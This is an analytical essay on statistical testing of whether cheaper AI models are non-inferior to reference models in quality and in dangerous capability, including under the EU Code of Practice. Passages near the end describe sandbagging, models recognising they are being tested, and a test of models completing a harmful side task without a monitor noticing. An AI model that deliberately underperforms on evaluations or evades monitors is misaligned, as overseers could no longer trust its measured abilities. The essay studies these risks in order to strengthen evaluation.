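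Later work supports the idea that student models inherit more than skills from their teachers. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that student models consistently picked up their teachers' value preferences, even though the training data came from ordinary tasks. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) used one judge to supervise training and a different one to evaluate the result. This separation is sensible, but as the paper acknowledges, it cannot rule out overlap in what the models learned earlier. Customers often cannot be sure that a judge is unrelated, because few developers disclose whose outputs they trained on.

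When a company distils its own reference model into a cheaper substitute and then uses the reference model as the judge, two biases push the result in opposite directions. The judge may favour its own answers, which lowers the substitute's score, or favour the style of its student, the substitute, which raises it. Li and colleagues found a slight sign that the bias towards students is stronger. They compared models' ranks on AlpacaEval, where a version of GPT-4 was the judge, with their ranks in Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes. GPT-4 itself ranked one place higher with the GPT-4 judge than with human voters, and three Vicuna models ranked 1.33 places higher on average. Four models are too few to establish which bias is stronger, so an evaluator should use a different judge.

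### Panels of judges

A panel of models from different developers should dilute any one judge's favouritism. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites earlier work in which panels of small, diverse models outperformed a single large judge on six datasets. But Kohli's own panel of nine models from seven families was only slightly better than its best member on one language-inference test (72.0% against 71.8%) and was worse than its best member on two others.

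The judges made too many of the same mistakes. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth about

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that comes to 2.2, and no number of similar judges could bring it above 2.6. The figure was 2.0 on a test of choosing between two answers. When all nine agreed on the first inference test, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

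A customer rarely knows in advance which judge is best, so a panel may still be a sensible choice. It works best against biases that differ between judges, such as family preference, provided that no member is related to either model or to the substitute's teacher. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of outcomes changed when one judge shared a family with one candidate, compared with a balanced panel. A panel offers little protection against a bias that most judges share. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly favoured markdown, so a majority vote among them would also favour it.

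### Human audits and blinded raters

People can check a judge by comparing a sample of the same pairs themselves. Suppose there are no ties and the judge agrees with people 65% of the time, roughly the rate in the study of stories. An audit of 200 pairs would measure the gap between the judge's win rate and the human one to within about 7 points, with 90% confidence. This would detect a bias as large as the story judge's, but not one of 3 points. Measuring the gap to within 2 points would take nearly 2,400 pairs, far more than the 620 that people would need to test the 45% threshold without a judge.

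The methods in the previous section for correcting a judge's marks can make a small audit more informative. *DIAL* (2026) similarly combines a limited number of human comparisons with those of several judges, corrected for position bias, and includes the uncertainty from both in its result.

Human verdicts are noisy too. Awuni and colleagues asked three researchers to compare 400 pairs. They excluded one researcher whose answers looked careless under rules set beforehand, and the other two agreed on 66.5% of pairs. If an evaluator counts such disagreements as ties, the win rate moves towards 50%, just as it does with a judge that reverses its verdicts.

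Blinding prevents raters from favouring a familiar name and takes almost no effort, so every human comparison should use it. The crowd workers in the imitation study were blinded, but the confident style still misled them. Raters also need the expertise and time to check facts, or at least a reliable reference answer. In 2023, a factual quiz revealed a loss that 255 blind comparisons had missed. Wherever a program can mark the answers to part of the job, the evaluator should therefore test that part separately and require the substitute to pass that test too.

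## Many tasks, many candidates and repeated replacements

When a substitute has to pass more than one test, the evaluator needs a rule for combining the results. For example, a customer who uses a model for ten tasks could require the average loss to be below the margin, or the loss on each task.

### The average or every task

The stricter rule needs no correction for running ten tests. A substitute that is unacceptable on one task can be approved only by passing that task's test by chance, which happens at most 5% of the time. Having to pass the other nine tests cannot raise that risk, just as having to pass the second test in TOST cannot.

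Requiring a substitute to pass every test reduces power. If ten independent tests each have 80% power, a substitute that performs as well as the original will pass all of them only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Raising that to 80% requires about 98% power on each test. With 10% churn and a 2-point margin, that means about 3,350 items per task, or 33,500 in total, whereas a test of the average needs about 1,550.

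A correction is necessary when passing any one test is enough to make a claim. If the substitute's true loss equals the margin on all ten tasks, it has a 40% chance of passing at least one, and a vendor could then advertise that task alone.

The two rules lead to different conclusions about the 8-bit cache that Kübler and colleagues tested on Llama 3.1 8B. In this table, calculated from their counts, the upper limit is the top of the 90% interval for the loss.

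| Benchmark | Items | Losses and gains | Net difference (points) | Upper limit | Non-inferior at 2 points? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 5,761 | 250 and 234 | 0.28 | 0.91 | Yes |
| GPQA (science) | 1,192 | 25 and 25 | 0.00 | 0.98 | Yes |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 541 | 23 and 23 | 0.00 | 2.06 | No |
| MATH | 5,000 | 448 and 347 | 2.02 | 2.95 | No |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 12,032 | 479 and 393 | 0.71 | 1.12 | Yes |
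| MuSR (multistep reasoning) | 756 | 16 and 20 | −0.53 | 0.78 | Yes |
| All items | 25,282 | 1,241 and 1,042 | 0.79 | 1.10 | Yes |

The cache passes on average but fails on two tasks. The IFEval score did not change, but 541 items are slightly too few to rule out a loss larger than the margin. On MATH the estimated loss is at the margin, so even a much larger test might not show whether the true loss is within it.

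The average also depends on the weights. Pooling the items gives MMLU-Pro 22 times the weight of IFEval. If each benchmark counted equally, the loss would be 0.41 points with an upper limit of 0.90, and the cache would pass even with a 1-point margin. Neither set of weights is based on what a particular customer sends. The weights should come from that customer's traffic and be fixed before anyone sees the scores.

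A reasonable compromise is to apply a narrow margin to the weighted average and a wider one to each task. With a 5-point margin per task, ten tasks need about 535 items each for an 80% chance that all ten pass.

### Methods built to find a loss

Kübler and colleagues propose three ways of combining benchmarks. The pooled test adds up the losses and gains across tasks and applies McNemar's test to the totals. The largest-drop test compares the biggest drop on any task, measured in standard errors, with simulations of how big it would be if no task had got worse. Fisher's method calculates a p-value for each task, multiplies the sum of their logarithms by −2 and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution.

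Kübler and colleagues simulated up to 20 tasks with 10% churn. The pooled test had the most power when every task lost 0.4 points, and the largest-drop test had the most when a single task lost 1.6 points. Fisher's method was in between both times. The choice of test mattered for one 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B, which had p-values of 0.21 by the pooled test, 0.014 by the largest-drop test and 0.013 by Fisher's method. Its largest drop was on GPQA, where it lost 17 questions and gained four. Kübler and colleagues flag a copy if any of the three p-values is below 0.05, which adds this copy to the seven that the pooled test had found. In theory that rule could raise the risk of a false alarm to 15%, although the risk was usually lower in their simulations.

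All three methods start from the hypothesis that performance has not fallen on any task, so a high p-value means only that they did not detect a loss. Using p-values from non-inferiority tests does not solve the problem. Fisher's method would then test the hypothesis that the substitute is unacceptable on *every* task, and rejecting that shows only that it is acceptable on at least one. For the 8-bit cache, the combined p-value at a 2-point margin would be below one in a trillion, even though the p-value for MATH alone is 0.51. A claim that the substitute is acceptable on every task should use the largest of the individual p-values as the combined p-value.

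### A loss in one group

Groups of users can be treated like tasks, but they are often much smaller. Suppose 5% of a company's requests are in Portuguese, and the substitute is 20 points worse on those and no worse on the rest. The overall loss is 1 point, so the substitute would pass a large test with a 2-point margin.

A random sample of 1,550 requests would contain only about 78 in Portuguese, and getting 1,550 Portuguese requests by random sampling would take a sample of 31,000. Collecting extra Portuguese requests and then giving them their true 5% weight in the average needs far fewer requests. If the company accepts a 5-point margin for Portuguese, about 250 Portuguese requests are enough at 10% churn.

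Public evidence is little help here. All the benchmarks in Singh's collection of compressed models are in English, so a vendor who cites such results has no basis for a claim about Portuguese. The company should name in advance the groups it cares about. If it tests 40 groups for a loss at the 5% level and none has a real loss, it can expect to find about two apparent losses by chance.

### Choosing among candidates

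A customer often tests several cheap models and keeps the best. The winner's score is then too high on average, because the customer has selected for luck as well as quality. Suppose ten candidates are equally good and each measured loss has a standard error of 0.8 points. If the errors were independent, the best candidate would look about 1.2 points better than it is. The bias is smaller when the errors are correlated, as they are when all ten candidates are tested on the same items and compared with the same reference model. With a correlation of 0.5, the bias would be about 0.9 points, which is nearly half of a 2-point margin.

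One remedy is to test each of the ten candidates at the 0.5% level instead of 5%, which takes nearly twice as many items. Choosing a winner first and testing only that one on fresh items usually takes fewer answers. The customer might run all ten candidates on 300 items, choose one, and test it on 1,550 new items at the 5% level. That requires 4,550 candidate answers, compared with about 29,000 for testing all ten at 0.5%.

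Singh's comparison of the compression methods GPTQ and AWQ, described earlier, shows how easily a choice between close candidates can change. Each of the five random seeds selected 128 text passages to guide the rounding, and both methods used the same passages. In this table, the gap is the difference between the methods' average scores over the five seeds, and each range is the difference between a method's best and worst scores across those seeds. All values are in points.

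| Model | Benchmark | Gap | GPTQ range | AWQ range | Did the winner change with the seed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | MMLU | 1.2 | 4.1 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | GSM8K | 9.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 | No |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 3.1 | 6.4 | 2.9 | No |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GSM8K | 1.8 | 1.1 | 3.4 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | No |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 4.8 | 3.5 | Yes |
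| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 1.7 | 4.0 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 1.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 | Yes |

Three of the five reversals were on GSM8K, where 1,000 items were too few to separate the two methods even on average, so the two reversals on MMLU are better evidence. On MMLU, the spread between seeds was 1.6 to 5.9 times the standard error from the choice of items. The five-seed averages were steadier. When Singh resampled the seeds and items, the method with the better average stayed ahead in more than 95% of resamples in six of the eight cases.

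A developer could make five copies and release the one with the best score. On MMLU, much of that copy's advantage would probably be real, because the seed mattered more than the choice of questions. On GSM8K, where the two mattered about equally, much of it could be luck. Testing the copy on new questions would show how much of the advantage remains.

### Stopping early

New test items cost money, so an evaluator may want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But repeatedly running an ordinary significance test and stopping at the first significant result inflates the false positive rate. With five equally spaced looks at the data, a two-sided test at the 5% level gives a false positive about 14% of the time when there is no real difference.

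Group sequential tests, which are common in drug trials, use a stricter threshold at each look to keep the overall risk at 5%. With five looks, the statistician Stuart Pocock's method passes the substitute if *D* + 2.12 standard errors is below the margin at any look, compared with 1.645 standard errors for a single test. The evaluator can also stop for futility, when the substitute has little chance of passing.

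*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies Pocock's method to stored results from models that answer questions about images, comparing 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50 models. When two models differed by more than 2 points, the test usually needed at most 40% of the items. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the whole benchmark, but testing could stop much sooner for pairs with almost no difference if the evaluator accepted equivalence within 2 points. The method distinguished 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 items. This comparison somewhat favors the method, because it could use up to 14,400 items when a pair was close.

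For a non-inferiority claim, the evaluator should stop only when the whole adjusted interval is below the margin. The items also have to come in random order, because a test on a benchmark sorted by subject might end before it reaches some subjects. The loss measured at an early stop will tend to be too small, since a run of items that happens to favor the cheaper model can end the test early.

Pocock's method requires the evaluator to fix the number of looks in advance. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) describes a procedure without a fixed schedule. At each step, the procedure calculates the probability that the full-size test would reject the null hypothesis, assuming the hypothesis holds for the remaining data, and it stops when that probability is high enough. Singh registered a plan for a similar test of compressed models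 but had not run it by August 2026.

### A different model for each query

A router sends each query to a cheap model or an expensive one, usually based on how hard the query looks. The substitute is the whole system, and the reference is the expensive model answering every query. Suppose the router sends 30% of queries to the cheap model, which does 6 points worse on them. The overall loss is 1.8 points, so the system could pass at a 2-point margin, but the entire loss would be on those queries.

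An operator can usually set a router in many ways, and choosing the cheapest setting that passes is another form of selection. In *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences on 19 groups of tasks. Their routers could also decline to answer, so each had to keep its error on answered queries below a limit and answer more than a minimum share of queries. They checked the routers on one sample and tested the chosen one on new data.

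| Rule for choosing a router | How often the rule found one to deploy | How often that router then broke a limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheapest that meets the limits | 91.8% | 32.2% |
| Choose on one sample, check on another | 63.0% | 21.1% |
| Meet the limits with 5 points to spare | 87.7% | 7.3% |
| Meet the limits with 10 points to spare | 86.3% | 1.8% |
| Allow for sampling error, with 5 more points to spare | 85.8% | 0.7% |

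The second row shows that checking routers on held-out data is not enough by itself. A separate sample removes the selection bias, but a router whose true error is exactly at the limit will still look acceptable about half the time, so the check also has to allow for sampling error, as a confidence interval does. The last three rules could pick a router costing up to 25% more than the cheapest qualifying one, but that freedom alone reduced the failure rate only to 24.4%. Some of the recorded failures must also be due to noise in the final test, since Hu and colleagues counted any result over a limit, however small the excess. The average excess was 3.15 points.

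Some routers come with a mathematical guarantee. *A note on conditional PAC-efficient reasoning in large language model routing* (Zeng and Jing, 2025) examines one that limits how often, on average over all queries, the router sends a query to the cheap model and gets an unacceptable answer. If the limit is 5% and 10% of the queries are about law, the router could send all the law queries to a cheap model that fails on half of them and still meet the guarantee.

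Zeng and Jing prove that protecting every query is nearly impossible without further assumptions. The router would have to send the expensive model almost every query on which the cheap model fails, without knowing in advance which queries those are. Protecting groups named beforehand is feasible if each group is common enough to supply calibration data. An answer can count as "unacceptable" here simply because it differs from the expensive model's answer. In that case, the guarantee is closer to a limit on changed answers than to a limit on worse ones, because it counts a corrected mistake as a failure.

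*Conformal Cascade* (2026) contrasts two other guarantees for systems that try a cheap model first. One limits the chance of exceeding a cost budget but does not limit any loss of quality. The other sets a minimum probability that the system's final set of possible answers includes the right one. With two models and an error setting of 5%, that minimum is 90%. Neither guarantee is a non-inferiority claim, since neither compares the system with the expensive model. If that model is right 97% of the time, a 90% guarantee allows a 7-point loss.

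### When each substitute becomes the next reference

Suppose a company replaces its model five times, each time with a cheaper one that is 1.5 points worse than the last. Each replacement is non-inferior to its predecessor at a 2-point margin, so every test result can be correct and the final model will still be 7.5 points worse than the original. Medical statisticians call this bio-creep.

Larger tests do not stop losses from accumulating when each substitute becomes the reference for the next. With 10% churn, a substitute that is 1.5 points worse passes a 1,550-item test about 15% of the time and a 24,700-item test 80% of the time. The larger test is working properly, because a 1.5-point loss is within the margin, and the problem is that the reference moves. Lev, Borovoi and colleagues (2026), in *A victim of its own progress*, describe the same risk for migraine drugs and recommend basing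 the margin partly on the reference drug's placebo-controlled trials, rather than only on its result in a later head-to-head trial.

Software makes the problem worse because updates are quick and cheap. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated policies for approving updates to diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients the software clears). They counted an update as acceptable if it was no more than 5 points worse on either measure and better on at least one.

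In one simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each update. In another, the proposals improved for a while, then alternated between declining and recovering. The table shows the final sensitivity, averaged over 50 runs. Specificity followed the same pattern.

| Each update has to be acceptable compared with | Steady decline | Rise, then ups and downs |
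| --- | --- | --- |
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every version approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update with the latest version allowed about nine replacements in the first simulation and lost 7 points. Comparing with the original prevented that loss, but in the second simulation the original was weak, so this policy let the software lose much of what it had gained since. Comparing with every approved version did well in both simulations, because each new version had to be acceptable next to the best one so far. This policy also had an error budget, which limited the expected number of bad approvals over any 15 rounds to 0.2.

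A customer could instead limit the total loss, for example to 2 points over five replacements. Dividing this equally gives each replacement a margin of 0.4 points, and at 10% churn every test would need about 38,600 items. Comparing each replacement directly with the original, using the full 2-point margin, would take only about 3,100 items per test, even if churn against the original has grown to 20%.

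This requires access to the original model, which its developer may have withdrawn. The customer can save the original's answers to a reserved set of items, though the set becomes less useful if later models are tuned to it. Otherwise, the customer can subtract the upper limit of each replacement's loss from the budget, but the chance that at least one of those limits is too low grows with every replacement.

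A third safeguard is to let a cheaper model go into service if it is non-inferior, but make it the new reference only if a superiority test shows that it is better than the old one. Most cost-cutting substitutes will not meet that standard, so the reference stays the same and small losses cannot accumulate. The reference still improves when a better model arrives, which avoids the weakness of a fixed original. In a related policy that Feng and colleagues tested, each improvement proven by a superiority test increases the developer's error budget, but merely alternating between two acceptable versions does not.

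Strict policies also delay good updates. When every proposal was 4 points better than the current version, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the simulation if proposals were compared with all approved versions, and 77.1% if they were compared with only the latest one. With the superiority rule added, it was 75.7%. This delay matters little to a customer whose substitutes are mostly a little worse than the original.

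None of these policies is reliable if the requests change enough to change the ranking of the models. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier error control assumes the data come from a single distribution. When Feng and colleagues simulated shifting rankings, the policy of comparing with every approved version ended with a sensitivity of 63%, while the original would have had 77%. They suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. Language models and their uses change faster than most diagnostic software, so a customer would probably need to repeat the comparison with the original, on recent requests, much more often than that.

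## Claims that a cheaper model is no more dangerous

A developer who releases a cheaper model may also claim that it adds no new danger. The developer argues that the reference model has already been judged acceptable, and that the substitute is no better at planning a cyberattack or designing a pathogen. The evidence comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what a model could do in a harmful domain if pushed to its best. The statistical test must therefore rule out a substitute that scores too high, rather than one that scores too low.

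*D* is still the reference model's score minus the substitute's, but *m* is now the largest increase in dangerous ability that would not matter. The claim succeeds if *D* − 1.645 standard errors is above −*m*. This is the second of the two TOST tests, used alone.

Careless testing can help a developer claim that a substitute is no more dangerous than the reference model. Bad prompts lower the substitute's scores, which would undermine a claim of equal quality but supports a claim of equal safety. Suppose two models can each complete 30% of a set of hacking tasks, but the testers developed their prompts and tools on the reference model. If the substitute completes only 15% of the tasks with those prompts and tools, it will look half as capable as it is.

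### How a low score can mislead

Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools or further training. Small failures of elicitation can matter when a score is close to a threshold. On one long virology task, Anthropic reported a score of 0.79 for Claude Sonnet 5, just under the 0.80 it treats as notable. Online databases had limited the model's requests, which made three subtasks impossible and affected 3.33% of trials. If all trials count equally, this could have lowered the score by up to 0.03, about three times the shortfall. Sonnet 5 also skipped small steps that earn marks. Anthropic did not take the result as a sign of lower ability, and applied its safeguards against biological misuse anyway.

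Anthropic also ran its biology tests on several training snapshots and on a version without safeguards, then reported the highest score on each test. Picking the best of several scores is a sensible precaution in a claim of safety, though it would be cheating in a claim of quality. The precaution only works if the reference model's score wasn't picked from a larger number of tries.

A model can also score low because it declines to attempt the task. Anthropic (2026) describes a test in which a model tries to carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. When the monitor could not read the models' reasoning, Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time. Haiku scored lower partly because it often declined to try, and someone might remove that tendency by retraining the model.

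The most troubling possibility is sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test and deliberately does worse. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes this among the risk scenarios in its template for developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). Cheaper models can already recognise tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model can correctly tell when it is in a testing environment, though it could not get around the test's restrictions. Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier Claude models that it was being tested, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Both findings make a low score weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, though neither shows that a model hid one.

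It used to be easier to infer from test results that a model was safe. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to "mitigate the risks"* describes a "proof by non-example" for older models such as GPT-3, in which evaluators ask the model multiple-choice biology questions, see that it helps no more than the internet does, and conclude that it is safe to release. GPT-3 was too weak for anyone to worry that it was deliberately underperforming.

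### The European rule

The EU has a rule for claims of this kind. It is in the chapter on safety and security in the Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI. Following the chapter is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the July 2025 text. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. Appendix 2 requires less of them for a "similarly safe or safer model", which they compare with a "safe reference model" separately for each risk.

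In *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025) explains the purpose using Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, listed from largest to smallest. If a developer trains all three at once, shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the others, it can put most of the effort into Opus.

A model qualifies as a safe reference model for a given risk if it meets all of these requirements:

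- It was on the market before the chapter's publication. Otherwise, it must have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office must have received the report.
- The developer has enough insight into its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models. For another developer's model, it assumes this only if the developer has everything a full assessment would need, including the model's parameters.
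- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then counts as similarly safe or safer if it meets three conditions:

- The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- On relevant "light-weight benchmarks" of both general ability and ability specific to the risk, all its scores are lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
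- There are no known differences in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think that it has risen.

The developer also has to allow for measurement error and missing information about the reference model with a "sufficiently wide safety margin".

A model that qualifies needs no independent outside evaluation of that risk before release. Its developer does not have to give outside evaluators free access after release or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update that the Code requires for a developer's most capable models. The developer must still send the AI Office a report justifying its use of the rule.

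Losing outside evaluation could matter most. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), nine outside groups tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before release, and at least one had access to a version without safety training. Two outside groups tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not Anthropic's largest type of model.

If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or to complete everything it skipped. Appendix 2 does not require the developer to withdraw the cheaper model in the meantime, although other parts of the Code require action if a risk is no longer acceptable.

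### How large is a negligible margin of error?

Appendix 2 gives no figure for the margin of error, the safety margin or a minor increase. A developer might read "within a negligible margin of error" as "not significantly higher". Suppose the reference model completes 12 of the 40 tasks in a hacking benchmark and the substitute completes 15. The substitute completes six tasks that the reference model fails, and fails three that the reference model completes. Its score is 7.5 percentage points higher, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 7 points lower to 22 points higher, so the difference is not significant.

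That reading treats a statistically insignificant difference as proof of equality, so a smaller benchmark makes the claim easier to support. If the substitute were truly 10 points better, a test of this size would fail to detect the difference almost three-quarters of the time.

The wording better fits a stricter reading, in which the error itself has to be negligible. If churn is 22.5%, as in this example, and there is no true difference, it takes about 560 tasks to show that the increase is below 5 points. Running that many is easy with multiple-choice questions but expensive when each task takes an AI agent hours.

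The safety margin should also make the test stricter. If *s* is the safety margin, a natural version of the rule is

*D* − 1.645 standard errors > *s* − *m*

When *s* is larger than *m*, the developer has to show that the substitute is less able than the reference model, and a noisy benchmark makes this harder. If a developer tolerates a 2-point increase (*m*) but thinks its testing may have missed 5 points of ability (*s*), the whole interval has to lie at least 3 points below the reference model. With the 40 tasks above, the substitute would have to score about 15 points lower than the reference model. As with any margin, the developer has to fix *s* and *m* before seeing the scores.

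The benchmarks must also follow the Code's general rules for evaluations, which require steps to reduce sandbagging and elicitation at least as good as a relevant attacker could manage. Running them with default prompts would therefore not be enough. The Code's glossary mentions large enough samples and statistical power as ways to show that results are accurate. The requirement that none of the substitute's scores be higher is also strict. If two equally able models took ten independent benchmarks, the substitute would have only about a one in 1,000 chance of scoring no higher on all ten, ignoring ties, so the requirement needs some allowance for error.

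The benchmarks still have to measure the relevant risks. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) point out that established benchmarks were not designed to measure the risks in the Code. METR warns that benchmark scores do not clearly show how much real harm a model could do.

Models that were on the market before July 2025 can serve as references without the Code's full assessment. This exemption was convenient when the Code began, because no model had yet completed the assessment, but the reference may have had only a superficial check. This weakness matters less as cheap models improve. Gemini 2.5 Pro was on sale before the Code appeared, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) reports that the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash significantly outperforms it on a range of benchmarks. Flash would therefore probably have failed the condition on general ability if Google had used 2.5 Pro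 as the reference.

### Borrowed evaluations

Google instead relied on its tests of Gemini 3 Pro, the larger model on which it had based Flash. In those tests, Pro had not reached any Critical Capability Level, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* defines as a level of ability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Because Flash was less capable, Google concluded that it was unlikely to reach one either.

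Anthropic and Google have since made similar arguments for several cheaper models, though their cards and summaries do not present these arguments as claims under Appendix 2.

| Cheaper model | Conclusions borrowed from | Evidence from the cheaper model itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro | General benchmarks showing lower ability |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 on AI research, Claude Opus 4.8 on new weapons | Automated tests only |
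| Gemini 3.8 Flash (September 2026) | Gemini 3.7 Flash | An assessment that found no "material increases" |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September 2026) | Claude Opus 5.5 | Automated tests, including three on known biological weapons |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (October 2026) | Claude Opus 5.5 and other larger models | Automated tests, including four on known weapons |

The case that Sonnet 5 is no more dangerous in AI research is fairly strong, because it scored lower than Mythos 5 on every automated test of that ability. An Opus model would not have been a safe upper limit on every test. On a test of writing a compiler, Sonnet 5 passed 76.1% of the complex checks, compared with 70.4% for the larger Opus 4.7 and 85.3% for Mythos 5. Sonnet 5 also beat both Opus models in the comparison at predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble, when it had only its own reasoning to use.

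A comparison based only on lightweight automated benchmarks may miss dangerous abilities that expert testers can find. Anthropic did not use expert testers or human trials to study Sonnet 5's biological abilities, because the model did not advance the frontier. Google did use expert testers with Gemini 3.7 Flash, another low-cost model, and some of them obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of two harmful scenarios. Google concluded that the model had reached its alert threshold for this risk. It judged that the model had not reached the critical level, because the average results were modest and the experts had to steer the model.

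One month later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) used the 3.7 results to conclude that the new model was also unlikely to reach a critical level. The card advertises better software engineering, a skill closely related to hacking, and 3.7 Flash had already reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Even a small increase may matter when the reference model is already close to a limit. The conclusion may well be correct, but the card gives no scores for the dangerous abilities, so a reader cannot tell how large an increase Google would have considered material.

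### When less capable means less dangerous

Less capable models are often less dangerous, especially within one family. Anthropic did not optimise Sonnet 5 for cyberattacks, so it attributes any hacking skill the model has to its general ability. A larger model trained on the same data with the same methods will probably be better at hacking. There is less reason to expect a compressed copy of a model to be less dangerous than the original, because a copy that keeps nearly all of the original's useful abilities will probably keep its dangerous ones.

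*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) argues that general scores alone are not enough. A model below the frontier in general ability may still have the knowledge needed to cause a particular kind of harm. Haiku 5.5 is a mild example. Anthropic rates its ability to help develop new biological weapons well below that of Mythos 5.1, but Haiku beat both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 at predicting RNA sequences' properties, which was one part of a single test. Haiku had trouble designing new sequences from those predictions, which supports Anthropic's overall judgment, but a general index would not have revealed its strength at prediction.

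A cheaper model can also be less dangerous than its general capability suggests. Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 on Anthropic's index of general capability, close to the 169.12 of Opus 5.5, but Anthropic estimates that it is well below Opus 5.5 at helping to develop new weapons. Anthropic therefore gave Sonnet 5.5 the narrower safeguards it had used for Opus 5. It based that decision on the biological evidence, because the index scores alone would have been a reason to treat the two models alike.

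Developers can also change a dangerous ability on purpose. The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering the training data, and METR's template suggests removing hazardous chemical and biological material. Suppose a developer removes cyberattack material from a new model's training data, and the model scores 80% on a hacking test instead of 90%. Its general ability might hardly change. A developer could also train a small model heavily on hacking, making it dangerous in that field but weak in general.

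How reassuring the lower score is depends on the reference model. The filtered model is less able to hack than an unfiltered version would be, but an unfiltered version that nobody has assessed or put on sale cannot be a safe reference model under the Code. If the developer's previous model scored only 35%, the new one would clearly fail a comparison with it. If the developer also releases the new model's parameters publicly, attackers can try to train the missing skills back in, so a fair test of its dangerous abilities would include such retraining.

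Evidence that a cheaper model is less capable than the reference model does not show that it has the same safeguards. If a developer considers a powerful model acceptable because only vetted customers can use it, a slightly weaker model that anyone can buy may be more dangerous. The Code's third condition therefore requires the developer to compare safeguards as well as abilities.

### Ten attempts for the price of one

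A lower price can make a model more dangerous even if it is less capable. Suppose the reference model breaks into a test network in 20% of attempts at $10 each, and a substitute does so in 5% of attempts at $1 each. The substitute is safer per attempt, but an attacker with $10 can run it ten times. The chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one success is about 40%, twice the reference model's. To be no more dangerous at this budget, the substitute could succeed in at most about 2.2% of attempts.

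This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. But some targets are harder than others, and a model may fail on the same one every time. The table shows three substitutes that each succeed in 5% of single attempts on average.

| Pattern of success | At least one success in ten attempts |
| --- | --- |
| 5% chance on every target | 40% |
| 50% chance on one target in ten, none on the rest | 10% |
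| Certain success on one target in 20, none on the rest | 5% |

In the last two cases, the reference model is still more dangerous at equal spending. An evaluator should therefore run the ten attempts on each task and count the tasks where at least one succeeds, instead of extrapolating from single attempts.

The attacker also has to recognise a success. This is usually easy with a computer break-in, but someone with ten laboratory protocols may not know which one works, and trying each could be slow and expensive. The example is therefore more relevant to hacking than to biological weapons.

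Finally, the example assumes that the model is the only cost. If each attempt also costs $10 in equipment or labour, one attempt with the reference model costs $20. That is not enough for two attempts with the substitute ($22), and even two would succeed less than 10% of the time. With these success rates, the substitute loses its advantage once the other costs exceed about $1.70 per attempt. The risk of detection also reduces that advantage, because a failed attack may alert the target or lead the developer to close the attacker's account.

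Developers should therefore compare the models both per attempt and at equal spending, preferably at several budgets. At $100 in the original example, the chances are 89% for the reference model and 99% for the substitute, so a comparison at that budget alone would hide most of the difference. Developers should calculate spending from the actual cost per attempt, since a model with cheap tokens may use more of them.

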